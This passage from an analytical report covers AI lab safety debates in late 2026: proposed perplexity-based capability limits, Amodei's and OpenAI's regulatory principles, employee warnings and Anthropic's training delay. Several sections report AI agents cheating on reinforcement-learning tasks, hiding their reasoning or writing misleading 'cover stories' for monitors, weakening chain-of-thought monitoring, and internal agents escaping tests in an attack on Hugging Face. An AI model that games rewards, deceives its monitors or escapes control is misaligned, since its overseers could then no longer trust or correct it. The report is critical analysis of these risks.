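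Pachocki acknowledged that a limit on agents based on perplexity would miss gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and other improvements made after the first stage of training. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress that made agents useful. The "other measurements" would have to cover these later gains, but Pachocki did not specify them.

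Pachocki also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In the same article, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki wanted to see progress first, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but he did not say how anyone would measure that progress or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia noted in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). No company can violate the limit until developers settle those points.

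### Who should stay in control

In the same week, Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Anthropic was too willing to let AI systems exercise authority that should stay with people. Amodei called the allegation "absurd" on 25 November, Business Standard reported. He argued that his critics had confused letting AI govern people with letting it do particular jobs, such as driving or writing software, under less supervision.

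Amodei also named areas where AI autonomy might need restricting: systems that help build their successors, deployments that could destroy many jobs, and alignment research. Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors and to research alignment, so he was describing a danger in his own company's work. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while selling products that automate more and more tasks. The same complaint applies to Anthropic, which had recently made automatic approval the default in its coding agent.

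On 30 November Amodei published a second part to his September essay, with five principles for a law that would apply only to the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Regulators can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
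3. Every leading company admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency sets the thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no values.

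The references to internal use are the biggest change for agents, because a law that applied only at release would not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under the waiting period, a company that finished training a model on 1 March could use it for safety research immediately, but could not use it to design its successor until 30 April at the earliest. The company could presumably keep using its older models for design work in the meantime.

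Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for industry-wide standards. The first is that the standards should limit "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor its models.

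They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This goes further than Pachocki's argument about monitoring, since it implies that better alignment would never be enough by itself. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They didn't say what would count as surrendering control, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

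Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the two essays differ most over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wanted a law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Altman and Brockman described standards that developers would agree on among themselves, and gave governments no specific role.

Amodei's plan drew objections from opposite sides. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was not enough and promoted his bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

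### The employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees made their concern public before most of these executives did. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had over 1,100 signatures when it appeared in July, and Amodei used almost the same title two months later. The number of signatures shows that the worry extended beyond a few departing employees, but not how worried each signatory was or how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

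Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that he had seen for himself how fast the systems were improving, and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. He still thought American developers could reach an agreement, and believed the Hugging Face attack had made this more likely.

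Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", although he believed Anthropic was trying its best. NPR found that many AI researchers shared some version of Coxon's concern but others did not, so he was wrong if he meant everyone who builds AI.

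### What the anonymous employees said

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, is the fullest account of private opinion. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

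The sources were particularly worried about two problems. First, developers train agents partly by rewarding success on practice tasks (reinforcement learning), and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, models were showing less of their reasoning. The sources said some had hidden it entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

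Some of the debate was about keeping the best models inside the companies and giving outsiders only limited access through products. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's report, neither spokesperson denied that employees held these fears.

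Anthropic's reply is right about the risk to outsiders, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were already in internal use. Holding back a release protects the public from product faults and from criminals who would misuse the model, but it does much less to stop an agent from escaping the company's own tests.

### How far anonymous testimony can be trusted

More than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled colleagues. If they spoke independently, their accounts are good evidence of serious arguments inside both companies. Employees who owned Anthropic shares also had some reason to keep quiet, because the company had gone public five days earlier.

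Their number is weak evidence of how common the fear was. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the companies and did not say how many were in each group. Worried people may also have been more willing to talk, and several may have been repeating the same conversation or internal message. A statement that "many" employees agree could describe a majority or a vocal minority.

The claims about the models themselves are harder to assess because Axios published no transcripts or measurements. Readers can't tell how often a model hid its reasoning, in what kind of test, or whether it was trying to deceive anyone. A model may leave a step out of its chain of thought to hide something, or just because it no longer needs to write the step down. METR and Redwood Research could distinguish between motives in the Hugging Face attack because they had the agents' messages and reasoning.

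Pachocki's essay supports part of the anonymous account. Pachocki, who was responsible for OpenAI's research, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable and that models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning. He did not say that OpenAI's newest models had invented cover stories, so that more alarming accusation still comes only from unnamed sources.

### Where staff and executives part

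By November, executives and the employees who spoke out largely agreed about the problem. Both groups said that AI systems' abilities were advancing faster than the means of controlling them, and both wanted rival companies to slow down together. Pachocki's statement that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring was similar to what the unnamed sources said.

Executives and employees disagreed more about what to do if the problem remained unsolved. Some employees wanted to stop training. Amodei called a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not name a test that would change his mind.

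Amodei was also more optimistic than Hubinger about Anthropic's work. He wrote of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small", in a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both statements can be true, since Amodei was describing what good choices could achieve and Hubinger was describing a plan that Anthropic did not yet have. But someone who thinks the risk depends mainly on careful work will see much less reason to stop than someone who thinks a scientific problem is still unsolved.

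The disagreement is also about trust. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An executive who says "we may slow down" is asking staff to trust the company's judgement when it has the most to lose by slowing down. Outside evaluators could help by giving employees someone else to tell when they think the company is making a mistake.

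### Anthropic's pause pledge and its November delay

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

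In the 30 November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. He said that no incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

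Some reports confused training with release. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* first says that Anthropic had delayed the "release" of a model, but later describes a delay to pretraining. Anthropic delayed the training of that one model and, as a separate measure, also seems to have held back the wider release of some others. Freedom Bunker reports that general release of new frontier models was on hold until Anthropic got better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* limits the hold to "some newer models", which fits better with Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

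Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That suggests Anthropic did more than its revised policy required, since it delayed without the large lead the policy mentions. But he said in a footnote that smaller-scale work would recover some, though far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

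METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year in which Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks would still bring as much progress as about 21 months at the earlier rate. The actual delay affected only part of the work. It gave the safety staff more time but could not undo the acceleration that worried Amodei.

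The February change and the November delay are different kinds of evidence. A pledge lets outsiders predict what a company will do and complain if it breaks its word, but the company gives up nothing until it has to keep the pledge. Anthropic gave something up as soon as it delayed, though Amodei described its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic looked more worried in November than it had in February, but outsiders had less assurance that it would pause the next time.

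### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics accused the companies of warning about AI for their own benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report linking the September warnings to planned share sales and the American midterm elections. Experts quoted in the report thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons.

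Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week training delay. They had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The rise therefore does not prove that talking about safety raises a company's share price, but it does suggest that investors were not very worried about the delay.

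The steps that accompanied the warnings are a better test:

| Step | Cost to the company | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September | Research time, at what OpenAI called "a real competitive cost" | Its own controls had just failed |
| OpenAI published its perplexity scores | Rivals can see where it stands | Outsiders can't verify the scores, which also advertise its progress |
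| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks on its next model | Better security also protects the model from theft |
| Anthropic stopped using each new frontier model for capability research for 14 days | Two weeks without its best assistant | Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt |
| Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Fewer people to improve models and products | A newly listed company needs good security anyway |

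Publicity alone is a poor explanation for all of these, since a company that only wanted attention could have published the essays without changing its staff, schedule or scores. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it planned to start pretraining. However, the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, but it also means that Amodei presented an already public delay as a new act of caution.

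Amodei cited a larger sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, he said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The same critic notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. The company was evidently willing to delay some models while it kept selling others.

The charge that the companies want rules to suit themselves fits some of their proposals better than others. Le Pogam argued that big developers can afford lawyers and will use regulation to keep newcomers out. Much of Amodei's proposed law would burden Anthropic more than a start-up, because it would exempt smaller companies, let states impose stricter rules and leave developers open to lawsuits. But it would also make every rival wait at least 60 days where Anthropic now waits 14, which would suit a company that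 sincerely feared a race or one that wanted to slow its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI also both supported tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

Both companies also described the problem in ways that spread the blame. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". This is good advice, but it also kept attention on a rival's failure. Pachocki noted in September that OpenAI's agents had not tried to manipulate people during the attack, then cited incidents involving a "non-OpenAI model" as a likely case of motivated reasoning. Altman and Brockman wrote that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards. Competition does make caution harder, but OpenAI's own staff let the July tests continue after an alert.

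Lobbying allows a more direct comparison between what companies say and what they do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who often criticises AI companies, accused technology companies of asking for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. At the same time, OpenAI's representatives were telling reporters that developers needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate them. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those bills, but its lobbying is better evidence than its essays of which audits it would accept.
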